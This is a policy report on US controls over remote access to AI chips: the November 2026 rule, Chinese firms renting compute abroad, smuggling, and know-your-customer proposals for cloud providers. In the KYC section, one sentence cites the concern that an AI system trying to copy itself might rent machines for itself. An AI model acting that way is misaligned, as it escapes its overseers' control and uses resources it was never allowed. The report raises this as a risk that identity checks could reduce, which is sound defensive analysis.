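The new limit is less than half the 26.9 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have let a small buyer import each year. The older limit applied to chips that a buyer acquired and was not available to Chinese-owned buyers, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, BIS has chosen a fairly low limit for the companies it is most worried about.

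### What a provider has to find out

Before November, a provider in Malaysia could rent out chips knowing little more about a customer than whether it would pay. It now has to establish who ultimately controls each large customer. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate direct and indirect ownership by people in Macau or the embargoed countries.

The number of chips is the easiest part to determine, because the provider already counts them for billing. A cloud with only 700 H100s and no links to other data centres can't exceed the threshold.

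Ownership is harder to verify. A customer may give a Singapore address but belong to a holding company elsewhere, which belongs to a group in Shenzhen. The provider would need company records and perhaps a signed declaration. It would also need to check again later, because a customer that was Singaporean-owned when it signed a three-year contract might have a Chinese parent by the second year.

Resellers make it harder for a data centre to know who is using its chips. If a data centre rents 2,000 H100s to a local company, which re-rents 800 of them to a Chinese developer, the data centre has one local customer but is indirectly providing 12.7 million TPP to a Chinese one. To find this out, it would probably have to require the reseller to disclose its customers, and the reseller might not want to reveal them to a competitor.

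A provider that relies on the exemption for recommendation systems also needs to know what the chips are used for. The provider doesn't need a licence to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese-owned online retailer that uses them to suggest products, but it does need one if the retailer uses them for a shopping chatbot. Both services constantly exchange data with shoppers, so they may look similar to a provider that doesn't read its customers' work. The provider may have little evidence beyond what the customer tells it.

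The chip's seller has to ask some of the same questions before shipping. A server maker needs to know which tenants a new data centre expects, so the data centre may have to tell its supplier who its future customers are. Requirements to identify all foreign customers, whatever the size of the rental, would go further.

A provider that can't get clear answers has good reason to refuse the customer or keep it below 758 chips, because losing one rental usually matters much less than losing access to future Nvidia chips. A customer mistaken for Chinese-owned might therefore lose its service, and it would get little compensation under the large clouds' standard contracts.

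### What lawyers contest

The biggest dispute is whether BIS had the power to issue the November rule without Congress. FDD Action argues that existing law gives BIS no authority to require a licence for remote use of a chip, so it wants the Remote Access Security Act. Latham & Watkins refer more cautiously to what "many perceive" as a gap, and the Institute for Security and Technology describes the bill as a clarification. If the bill only clarifies a power BIS already has, the November rule has a stronger legal basis.

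BIS attached the condition to the chip, as it had with the H200, and avoided claiming that the rental itself was an export. Export controls have long depended on what a buyer intends to do with a product, so BIS can reasonably argue that refusing to ship chips to a data centre that will serve Chinese companies is nothing new. It calls the rule a "logical extension of existing controls". Wiley's lawyers think the rule makes the exception for cloud computing much narrower without entirely overturning the old position.

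The argument is weaker for chips that are already abroad. When a Malaysian provider takes on a Chinese customer, its chips stay in the same racks and keep the same owner. Under the 2009 and 2014 opinions, the provider was only selling a service. BIS now treats the new use as a transfer within Malaysia. It helps BIS that the export regulations define a transfer to include a change in an item's end use, but a provider could reply that it has always used the chips for the same purpose, renting out computing power.

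American law applies to the Malaysian provider because the chips it uses are covered. The export regulations apply to American-origin items wherever they are, and the foreign direct product rule extends them to some goods made abroad with American technology. BIS kept the worldwide version of this rule for advanced chips when it cancelled the Diffusion Rule. American officials would still find it difficult to punish a company with no staff or property in the United States. The warning about future export restrictions may worry such a company more than a fine would, since it can't expand without new chips.

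Lawyers also dispute BIS's account of how the law applied in the past. Morrison Foerster calls its statements on the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies "significant but contestable". Wiley concludes that export controls didn't prevent providers from offering remote access before November, which gives them a good defence. A provider that had relied on BIS's published opinions could fairly object to being penalised for it. The dispute matters most to providers with large Chinese customers. These providers have to decide by February whether to apply for a licence, and applying means giving BIS details of what they have been renting out.

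BIS could also change how it counts computing power towards the threshold after the comment period. Its explanation refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes a limit on access for "companies". If two unrelated Chinese customers each rent 400 H100s from the same data centre, neither exceeds 6.4 million TPP, but together they have 12.7 million. A cautious provider would add them together until BIS says otherwise. Hyperscalers face a similar problem with the definition of linked data centres, because they connect their sites so that customers can move work among them. If the definition is read broadly, a hyperscaler might have to add up a Chinese customer's chips across several countries.

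The Remote Access Security Act would make clear that BIS can regulate rented computing power from then on, including when the chips are in the United States. Until it passes, a Malaysian provider may need a licence for a rental that a competitor in Virginia can offer without one.

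## Do Chinese AI companies depend on rented chips, and do the controls work?

Chinese AI companies rent a great deal of American-designed computing power outside China, but nobody has published a reliable figure for how much. Current estimates imply that rental supplies between a fifth and nearly half of the advanced computing power they can use. The November 2026 rule, now about two weeks old, has already disrupted this trade in South-east Asia, but it will take much longer to find out whether the rule slows Chinese developers down.

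### Known contracts

Chinese companies can rent chips they can't legally buy, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* reports that Tencent signed contracts worth $1.2 billion for 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese provider, and that INF Tech rented 2,300 through a data centre in Indonesia. INF Tech's rental was nearly eight times the size at which a provider now needs a licence.

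Much of the business is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre (cited in Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). The United States put Speedmatrix on its trade blacklist on 24 November, along with Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China. A company that holds chips abroad for Chinese customers could rent them out lawfully or smuggle them into China, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which it is doing.

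DayOne, a Singapore company with data centres in Johor, earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer. Reuters believes that customer is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, according to the Korean article *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026). ByteDance also rents from American companies. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an interview about the AI Diffusion Rule, Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis called ByteDance a top customer of Oracle and Google.

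The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Chinese customers had reserved computing power in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand for five to seven years. It also counted at least eleven Chinese state-linked entities that had tried to get restricted American technology through clouds in other countries.

### How much they rent

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives the widest range, estimating the total at between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents.

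To get the upper figure, King started with the 20 million or so H100 equivalents that chip companies sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies without a cloud business leaves 16 million, subtracting what the leading American laboratories use leaves 11 million, and further adjustments leave 9 million. Chinese companies could rent all 9 million only if nobody else rented any, so the figure is a poor guide to actual use. King based the lower figure on rentals that journalists have reported, and thinks the true number is probably close to it if those reports are accurate.

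| Estimate | H100 equivalents rented | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| King's upper limit | 9 million | Everything that cloud companies could offer for rent |
| ChinaTalk's simulation, cited by King | About 1 million | Many random draws from uncertain inputs |
| King's lower limit | 670,000 | Rentals reported in the press |
| Tencent and INF Tech contracts alone | About 43,000 | 17,300 Blackwell chips, each worth about 2.5 H100s |

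King's upper limit is thirteen times the lower one. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, says in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that rental could increase China's computing power by at least 60%, but it takes that figure from King, so it isn't a separate estimate. BIS did not quantify the problem when it announced its rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

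How much Chinese companies depend on rented chips also depends on how many they own. King's 60% figure implies that they own about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, in which case rental would supply about 38% of their total. The ChinaTalk simulation implies a rental share of at least 44%.

However, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. If that excludes rented chips, King's lower figure would be only 19% of the combined total. The author based the estimate on how much computing power China's AI industry seems to need, and admitted to a lot of guessing. A colleague who counted the supply of chips got almost the same answer, and the two compared results only afterwards. Both could still be wrong, and ChinaTalk attributes some of the uncertainty in the supply count to how little is known about smuggling.

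Losing even the lowest of these shares would hurt Chinese developers. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on visits to several leading developers there, reports that shortages of computing power are holding them back. It cites an estimate that the whole Chinese AI industry has about as much computing power as OpenAI alone. That estimate is well below ChinaTalk's total.

### What has happened since the rule

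The market began to react before BIS announced anything. On 12 November, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were trying to reserve Nvidia chips abroad before the rules changed, though Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) notes that the story relied on three unnamed people. A day later, bankers said that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026). The Megaspeed investigation was already worrying the industry, so the rule can't explain the whole slowdown.

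After the rule took effect, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), citing the Financial Times, also reports that Dell and Supermicro told buyers about the halt. The Chinese outlet Yicai described the suspension as temporary in *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026).

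Some sellers have gone much further than the law requires. Two people told CNBC that companies selling Nvidia chips now refuse to supply smaller AI clouds that will rent any chips to Chinese companies. Nvidia itself had earlier limited such rentals to half of a customer's chips (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). BIS would still let a data centre rent about 750 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence, but a provider that can't get chips can't use that allowance.

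The largest figure for lost business is $12.58 billion of AI cloud contracts delayed or cancelled since the rule. It comes from AIAIAI.FYI's news digest *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which attributes it to SemiAnalysis. At the price Tencent paid in Japan, that sum would rent about 157,000 Blackwell chips, or more than half of King's lower estimate. But the figure includes delayed contracts, which may go ahead once the provider has a licence. Some of the contracts may also have been for unbuilt data centres, in which case Chinese developers have lost future capacity but can keep using what they have.

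Some chips appear to need new users. Stan reports that thousands of Nvidia B300s, a Blackwell model, have gone up for sale, many of them first meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. Rental prices for the B300 have fallen about 7% in a month. The drop is modest and could have other causes, but it is what one would expect if large customers had to leave part of the market.

A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project told Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, that up to half of the future capacity signed for in South-east Asia "may not happen". The manager said operators had reserved more electricity than they were sure to need, to lock in the price. Some of the capacity now being lost might therefore never have been built anyway.

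### Malaysia and China respond

Malaysia has a lot to lose, since data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, and the United States was its largest foreign investor, ahead of China and Singapore. Its trade minister told operators to comply with the American rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), while Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the government was asking Washington what the rule required. Malaysia also told operators not to host or serve the blacklisted companies. It is considering a law that would let the government monitor how data centres use powerful chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)).

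Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has been less accommodating. On 1 December he told parliament he was concerned about the restrictions. He said Malaysia would accept American conditions on where American companies send the chips they make there, but would not agree to stop Chinese companies from investing and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His remarks were mostly about manufacturing, so they don't show how far Malaysia would go to protect Chinese companies that rent chips.

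China's commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes no details of them.

### Should Chinese companies be able to rent?

The case for cutting off rental is that a rented chip does the same calculations as a bought one, and the developer keeps the model when the contract ends. Rental also gave Chinese companies Blackwell chips, while the best they could hope to import was the older H200. TechSpot quotes a data centre executive in Singapore who called renting "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the latest hardware without breaking the export rules.

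Supporters of allowing rental reply that a foreign provider can monitor a rented chip and switch it off. The events of November support the claim about switching off, because BIS and Nvidia interrupted the supply of chips to Chinese companies' foreign cloud providers within days. They could not have done this to chips already in Shenzhen. But switching off a chip can't undo finished training, and a customer who expects to be cut off can copy the model beforehand. The threat also becomes less effective once the United States has carried it out, because Chinese companies then have a reason to avoid foreign clouds.

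The claim that renting chips to Chinese companies gives the United States an intelligence advantage was mostly theoretical. A provider can count a customer's chips and hours, but King knew of no provider that shared figures on Chinese rental with the US government. ChinaTalk's analysts called for ways to look into cloud companies' operations because officials had so little information.

Another argument against the rule is that rental keeps Chinese developers on American technology. Companies that train on rented Nvidia chips keep writing software for Nvidia's CUDA platform, and losing those chips would give them more reason to adapt their software to Huawei's. This drawback is real but probably smaller than it sounds, because Chinese developers who are short of computing power will tend to use Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's whenever they can get them. Nvidia opposed tighter rules for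 overseas data centres, but it earns money from selling to them.

Foreign data centres may be helping Chinese clouds expand, because the clouds can resell the capacity they rent. Tencent and Alibaba, which run two of China's biggest clouds, have both reportedly used chips abroad. Reuters' sources said that an unnamed major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to reserve capacity overseas. Some expect rental abroad to slow the growth of Chinese clouds by taking away their customers, but this evidence points at least partly the other way.

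In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) argues that the US government largely chose the Malaysian route, and for good reasons. That may explain why it lasted so long. But the benefits of being able to monitor tenants and cut off their access depend on the conditions the government attaches to rentals, and until November it attached almost none. Licensing large rentals could provide some of those benefits, because BIS could require regular reports in return for approval, but not if sellers refuse every Chinese tenant.

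American data centres remain the biggest gap. A Chinese company that loses its machines in Johor can apparently still rent in Virginia, and *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that it may also build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The rule could therefore move some Chinese training to the United States, where officials could observe or stop it more easily if Congress gave them the power. The Remote Access Security Act would do so, but IAPS warns that the Senate version covers only the rental of raw computing power, so a Chinese company could still train a model on a managed platform.

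### Smuggling, Chinese chips and distillation

Chinese developers have other ways to get powerful models, and the effect of the rule depends on how easily they can turn to them.

| Route | What the developer gets | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Renting abroad | The newest chips, with power and maintenance included | Licences for large rentals; sellers' refusals |
| Smuggled chips | Nvidia chips in China that no foreign landlord can switch off | Higher prices, legal risk, little support |
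| Chinese chips | A supply outside direct American control | Low output, partly because of a memory shortage |
| Distillation | Some of the abilities of a stronger model | Needs access to that model, and still needs chips |

Smuggling may be at least as important as rental. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If these chips are as efficient as the machines OpenAI was using in December 2025, they amount to about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, twice King's lower figure for rental. With the roughly 1 million that Chinese companies own openly, by Epoch AI's count, the total is 2.4 million, not far from ChinaTalk's.

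SemiAnalysis sells data of this kind, and much of its evidence is private, but part of the argument uses public trade statistics. China records the country where a server was made, while Taiwan records the country it ships to. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China, so most of these servers must travel through other countries. The trade category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may export, but the servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests many hold AI chips. Nanos and colleagues put this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be 220,000 chips.

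Legal chip purchases do little to help Chinese AI companies. King cites reports that licences limited each Chinese customer to 75,000 H200s. According to *NVIDIA приостановила поставки ИИ-серверов в Юго-Восточную Азию* (2026), from the Russian site ServerNews, Nvidia said in November that it had stopped supplying H200s to China.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, needs far less computing power than training from scratch. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of such answers takes about 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. A hundred H100s could do that in about 30 hours, and the rule wouldn't affect a rental that small. Distillation can therefore help a developer do more with a limited supply of chips, but the developer still needs a good model to start with and many more chips to serve its users afterwards.

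AIAIAI.FYI reports SemiAnalysis's forecast that Chinese laboratories may move training to China and run their finished models abroad. The rule makes this split attractive because a company can run a finished model in many small, unconnected data centres, each below the licence threshold, while a large training run needs its chips close together.

### What would show that the rule works

The falling prices and stalled loans show that the rule hurts data centre owners, but researchers would need evidence about Chinese developers themselves to show that it slows them.

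The most useful figure would be the number of chip-hours providers sell to Chinese-owned customers before and after the rule, including in American data centres. If rentals in Malaysia fell by 300,000 H100 equivalents and rentals in the United States rose by 250,000, the rule would have moved the work and barely reduced it. BIS could collect some of this data through licence applications, and its decisions on them will show how strict it is. If it grants most of them before the deadline of 17 February 2027, the rule may do little more than delay Chinese companies.

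Researchers could use trade statistics to check whether smuggled chips are replacing rented ones. If rentals fall while a growing number of expensive servers reach China through third countries, developers may be making that switch. Researchers would also have to account for any rise in Chinese chip production.

The rule's effect on model releases will take time to appear, because a model released in the spring of 2027 may have been trained mostly on chips rented before the rule. Researchers could then compare Chinese developers that relied heavily on chips rented abroad, as ByteDance appears to, with those that rented few. If the heavy renters began to train smaller models, raise prices or limit customers' usage, and the others did not, that would be good evidence that the rule was responsible. A wider overall gap between Chinese and American models would be weaker evidence, because American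 developers are also adding chips quickly and the gap could grow even without the rule.

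## What would know-your-customer rules for computing power require?

American cloud providers have no general legal duty to find out who their customers are. Export rules now make some chip buyers and foreign data centres screen their users, but those rules don't cover ordinary rentals of computing power in the United States. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule, an idea taken from banking, would make providers verify customers' identities and, in most versions, report the largest training runs to the government.

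### The duty in banking

American banks must verify a new customer's identity, find out who ultimately owns or controls a corporate customer, examine risky customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. These duties come from the Bank Secrecy Act and its amendments. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) enforces them.

The system took a long time to work. From 1972 to 1985 regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules and few banks complied, according to Egan and Heim. After regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, banks began to file far more reports. Customers also became more evasive. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so someone with $27,000 might deposit $9,000 on each of three days. Congress later made this practice, called structuring, a crime.

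Fighting financial crime cost financial institutions worldwide an estimated $274.1 billion in 2022, including $40.7 billion for American institutions. FinCEN's budget for 2024 was $229 million, so private companies do most of the work and pay for it.

The benefits of this spending are harder to measure. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of laundered money, but that figure leaves out the crimes the checks deterred and the investigations bank records helped. FinCEN has also struggled with shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and can hide their owners. In January 2024 it began requiring companies registered in the United States to report who controls them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted those formed in the country.

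### A threshold for computing power

Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that cloud providers should do a similar job, but only for customers with enough computing power to train a leading model. The threshold would be a total number of operations, which a provider can estimate from its billing records. They suggested starting at about the number used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold at the time.

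A customer near the threshold would supply proof of incorporation and a list of directors. It would also give the name, birth date, nationality and home address of each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it. The provider would check these details against government registers and ask what the computing power was for. It would then watch for changes in use, for example if a customer that said it was running a finished model appeared to be training a new one.

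Providers would report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government. Warning signs might include being on an American sanctions list, strong ties to a country of concern, money of unclear origin, or a request for far more computing power than leading models normally need. Providers would also keep records of the large sales they made or refused. The government could order them to pause or end a customer's service, and could fine providers that deliberately broke the rules.

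Egan and Heim also considered the possibility that an AI system trying to copy itself might rent machines for itself. Checking that every large customer is a real legal entity would make this harder.

A provider can't always tell in advance how much computing power a customer will use. But Egan and Heim argue that customers normally negotiate orders of this size with a sales team, so the provider can do its checks before it gives them access to the chips. If a customer's usage grew unexpectedly, the provider would issue warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut the customer off if it reached the threshold without passing the checks.

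The early check matters much more than the cut-off. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and a customer runs 50,000 H100s at 40% of their 16-bit peak. The warnings would come on days 30 and 47, and the customer would reach the threshold on day 59, when a 60-day training run would be almost finished.

The total also includes experiments and failed attempts. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing power as the final training run. A developer could therefore cross a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP while building a model whose final run took only 4 × 10²⁵.

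### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues, including Egan, later described a wider set of duties. They would give cloud providers four roles similar to those of airlines, which must maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to some people.

| Role | What the provider would do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protect the models and data on its machines | Stop thieves from copying a model's parameters |
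| Record keeping | Keep basic data on who uses how much computing power | Help investigators trace a harmful model to its developer |
| Verification | Check identities and some claims about the work | Confirm that a developer reported a large training run |
| Enforcement | Limit or end service to customers that break the rules | Refuse to run a model that lacks a required licence |

Providers already do much of the first two for business reasons. Verification is harder because a provider can't check what data the developer used, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without seeing the developer's code and data. Enforcement depends on the government having rules to enforce. For example, a provider can't turn away unlicensed models in a country that doesn't license them.

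The scheme leaves out managed model platforms, so it wouldn't affect the online shop's use of Claude on Amazon Bedrock. It would apply to the servers Anthropic uses to train Claude.

### The American proposal of January 2024

The US government has proposed a rule of its own, based on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first, Executive Order 13984, on 19 January 2021. It required the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of American infrastructure-as-a-service providers. The main concern was hacking. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that foreign hackers rented American servers for attacks and then quickly switched to new servers, which made the hackers hard to trace.

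President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 extended the plan to AI. It called for reports on foreign customers' large training runs and for identity checks by foreign resellers. BIS put both orders into one proposed rule, published on 29 January 2024. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*.

Each American provider would have to write and follow a customer identification program. The provider would first establish whether a customer and all its beneficial owners were "US persons", a term that covers citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone located in the United States. If they all were, the rule would require nothing more. An American start-up would still face the rule's further requirements if a French founder living in Paris owned 30% of it.

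The provider would collect each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, email address and telephone number, the places where the customer would use the service, and the IP address and time of each login. It would verify the customer's identity before opening the account and keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used. It would certify every year that its customer identification program was up to date.

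The identity checks applied no matter how little computing power a customer wanted. If the online shop were Canadian and wanted a free trial of one small server, AWS would have to identify the shop's owners. This makes sense for the first order, which was aimed at hackers, because they need far less computing power than AI developers do.

A provider would have to make sure its foreign resellers ran the same checks. If it knew that a reseller had failed to correct a problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

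A provider would have 15 days to report a deal that it knew could let a foreign customer train a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would name the customer and give the expected number of operations, the planned dates and the type of chip. It would also describe how the customer protected its model and any security breaches in the previous four years. BIS left the technical threshold to later notices, but the executive order had set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

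Even an investment could require a report to BIS, for example if an American provider paid for shares in a foreign developer partly with cloud credits and had reason to believe that the developer would use the credits to train such a model.

The Commerce Department could ban or restrict accounts for a foreign person with a pattern of using American clouds for cyberattacks. It could do the same to customers in a country where a significant number of people did so. A ban would last up to a year unless the department renewed it, and providers would have 180 days to apply it. Training a powerful model would not in itself be a reason for a ban.

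**Exemptions.** A provider could avoid the identity checks if the Commerce Department approved its program for detecting abuse. The program would look for warning signs such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity. In deciding whether to approve it, the department would consider whether the provider voluntarily helped criminal investigations and worked with other providers to detect abuse. Exempt providers would still have to report large training runs.

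Civil penalties could reach $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Deliberate violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

### One customer from sign-up to report

Suppose the rule were in force and Ipê, a fictional AI developer in São Paulo, wanted to rent 50,000 H100s in Virginia for 60 days. Its two founders own 40% and 35% of the company, and several small investors own the rest.

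In February, the provider collects Ipê's details and those of both founders. It doesn't need to identify the small investors unless one has substantial control. It checks the company against Brazil's business register and examines the founders' passports. If one passport looked false, the provider could refuse to open the account or restrict it during further checks.

Ipê signs the contract on 1 March. If the chips run at 40% of their 16-bit peak, its training run would use about 1.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is just above the order's provisional threshold, so the provider has to report the deal by 16 March. If Ipê had rented through a Brazilian reseller, the reseller would have had until 16 March to report to the provider, and the provider would have had until 31 March to pass the report on.

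On 20 March, BIS asks how Ipê protects its model, and the provider has until 4 April to answer. Ipê starts training on 1 April without waiting, because the rule requires a report but not permission.

Now suppose that on 1 May the Commerce Department decides that Ipê has repeatedly used American servers for hacking, and bans it. Providers don't have to apply the ban until 28 October, about five months after the training run ends. The provider could suspend Ipê sooner under its own contract, and the government could use faster sanctions powers. But although officials would have learned about the training run through the rule, the rule would not have given them a practical way to stop it.

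### What became of the proposal

The comment period ended in April 2024, and the Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the training reports and the reseller checks.

President Trump's 2021 order is still in effect. In March 2026, the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) extended the national emergency that the order depends on by another year. The Commerce Department could therefore still require cloud providers to check foreign customers' identities and to ban hackers. It would probably need a new order or another legal basis to bring back the training reports.

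The department has shown little sign of finishing the rule. AGORA still listed it as a proposal in March 2025. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of the department's 2026 plans, doesn't mention it among the planned, completed or withdrawn rules. The summary is selective, so the omission doesn't prove that the department has abandoned the proposal. The department has a long-term plan for a rule on certain transactions involving data centres, but doesn't expect to act on it within a year. As of December 2026, the 2024 proposal appears to be neither in force nor formally withdrawn, and providers have no duties under it.

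### California's cluster duties

California came close to enacting a KYC duty that covered American customers too. The duty was part of SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very large AI models, which the legislature approved in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month, arguing that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

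The bill's customer checks applied to operators of computing clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s working with 8-bit numbers. Operators had to carry out these checks when a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, broadly one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

The operator would have had to record the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer meant to train such a model. It would have had to keep the records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request. It would also have needed the ability to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models, which the federal proposal did not require.

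### Bills in Congress

In January 2026, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, prepared a bill that would give the Commerce Department 180 days to issue rules requiring American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Because the requirement would be set by law, a later president could not cancel it by revoking an order.

Providers would also have to send the verification to the intelligence agencies and the government's cybersecurity agency if the customer had links to a "specified foreign entity". The bill takes this term from tax law, where it includes companies controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. If officials found that such a customer was using the service for cyberattacks, the Commerce Department would have to ban the customer.

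The bill sets no threshold for training and doesn't require providers to report training runs, even though its title is about stopping foreign entities from training AI models. If a Chinese company trained a leading model in Virginia, intelligence agencies would receive its identity, but the bill would let it continue as long as it carried out no attacks. The department would also have to tell Congress each year what percentage of cloud customers were specified foreign entities. That would be more than researchers know now, but the percentage would count a customer with one server the same as one with 50,000 chips.

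Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, introduced a different bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June. Its sponsors say that current law stops cloud providers from giving customers' content or records to the government, even when the providers suspect misuse. According to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), the bill would let providers voluntarily report such suspicions to the Commerce Department.

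Moolenaar described the legislation in stronger terms, saying in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation to Close Loophole* that it will require companies to protect national security by "simply verifying the identity of their users". If the reporting is voluntary, a provider that doesn't want to lose a large customer can choose not to report that customer.

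Bills on frontier AI mainly regulate the models rather than who rents the servers. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a package from Senator Mark Warner that would create federal oversight of frontier models and the data centres that support them. Its central bill, S. 5061, would require companies that provide such models to give the National Security Agency access to them at least 21 days before release.

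| Scheme | Customers to identify | When the check applies | Power to stop a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim, 2023 | American and foreign | Near a high computing threshold | Government can order a pause or an end to service |
| Proposed federal rule, 2024 | Foreign customers and owners | Any account | Bans for cyberattacks, after 180 days |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | American and foreign | Enough computing power to train a covered model | Operator must be able to shut the customer's work down |
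| Gottheimer's bill, January 2026 | Foreign | Any account | Bans for cyberattacks by certain foreign customers |

### Cost and privacy

BIS estimated that its 2024 rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide largely because officials didn't know how many companies resold cloud services. Even the higher figure is less than half a percent of what American financial institutions spent fighting financial crime in 2022.

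The work would still be a burden for small companies. BIS estimated that an average provider would need 274 hours, or almost seven weeks of one employee's time, to learn about the rule and to set up and start its program. That is negligible for Microsoft but significant for a hosting company with five employees. BIS rejected an exemption for small companies because hackers could then rent from them.

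That reply works for hacking but not for AI training. A provider with only a few hundred H100s is far too small for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a rule meant only to find large training runs could safely exempt it. Egan and Heim's threshold would mainly affect the biggest providers, which already have large compliance departments.

Privacy is also a bigger problem for a rule that covers every account. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about harm to users who value the privacy and security of their data. The 2024 rule would have created large stores of identity details, payment information and login records, though it wouldn't have required providers to read customers' work. A thief who broke into one of these stores could learn, for example, which foreign journalists rented servers in the United States.

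Under the proposal, providers would have to restrict access to these records and protect them, for example by encrypting them. A high threshold would protect privacy better, because providers would collect far fewer records. A company that can spend tens of millions of dollars on one training run has usually given its bank the same information already.

### False names, resellers and split orders

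The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, agreed with the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposed measures would be ineffective. Some commenters on an earlier version in 2021 also thought skilled hackers would get around identity checks.

This objection is convincing for small accounts. A hacker who needs one server for a week can use a stolen identity, or break into an account whose owner has already passed the checks. The group that Microsoft sued over its Azure OpenAI service allegedly used login keys stolen from real customers.

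This argument is less convincing for an order of 50,000 chips, which involves months of negotiation and hundreds of millions of dollars. A false passport is unlikely to be enough, and the buyer would more realistically use a front company whose owners look harmless. If five people each hold 20%, none of them reaches the 25% ownership threshold, and the provider has to work out whether one of them controls the rest. Egan and Heim hoped that the new reports to FinCEN would help, but companies formed in the United States no longer have to file them.

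The 2024 rule relied on foreign resellers to check their own customers honestly, even though a reseller earns money from each customer it accepts. A reseller that could lose its supply of American computing power would have a reason to be careful, but only if the provider or the government sometimes inspected its records.

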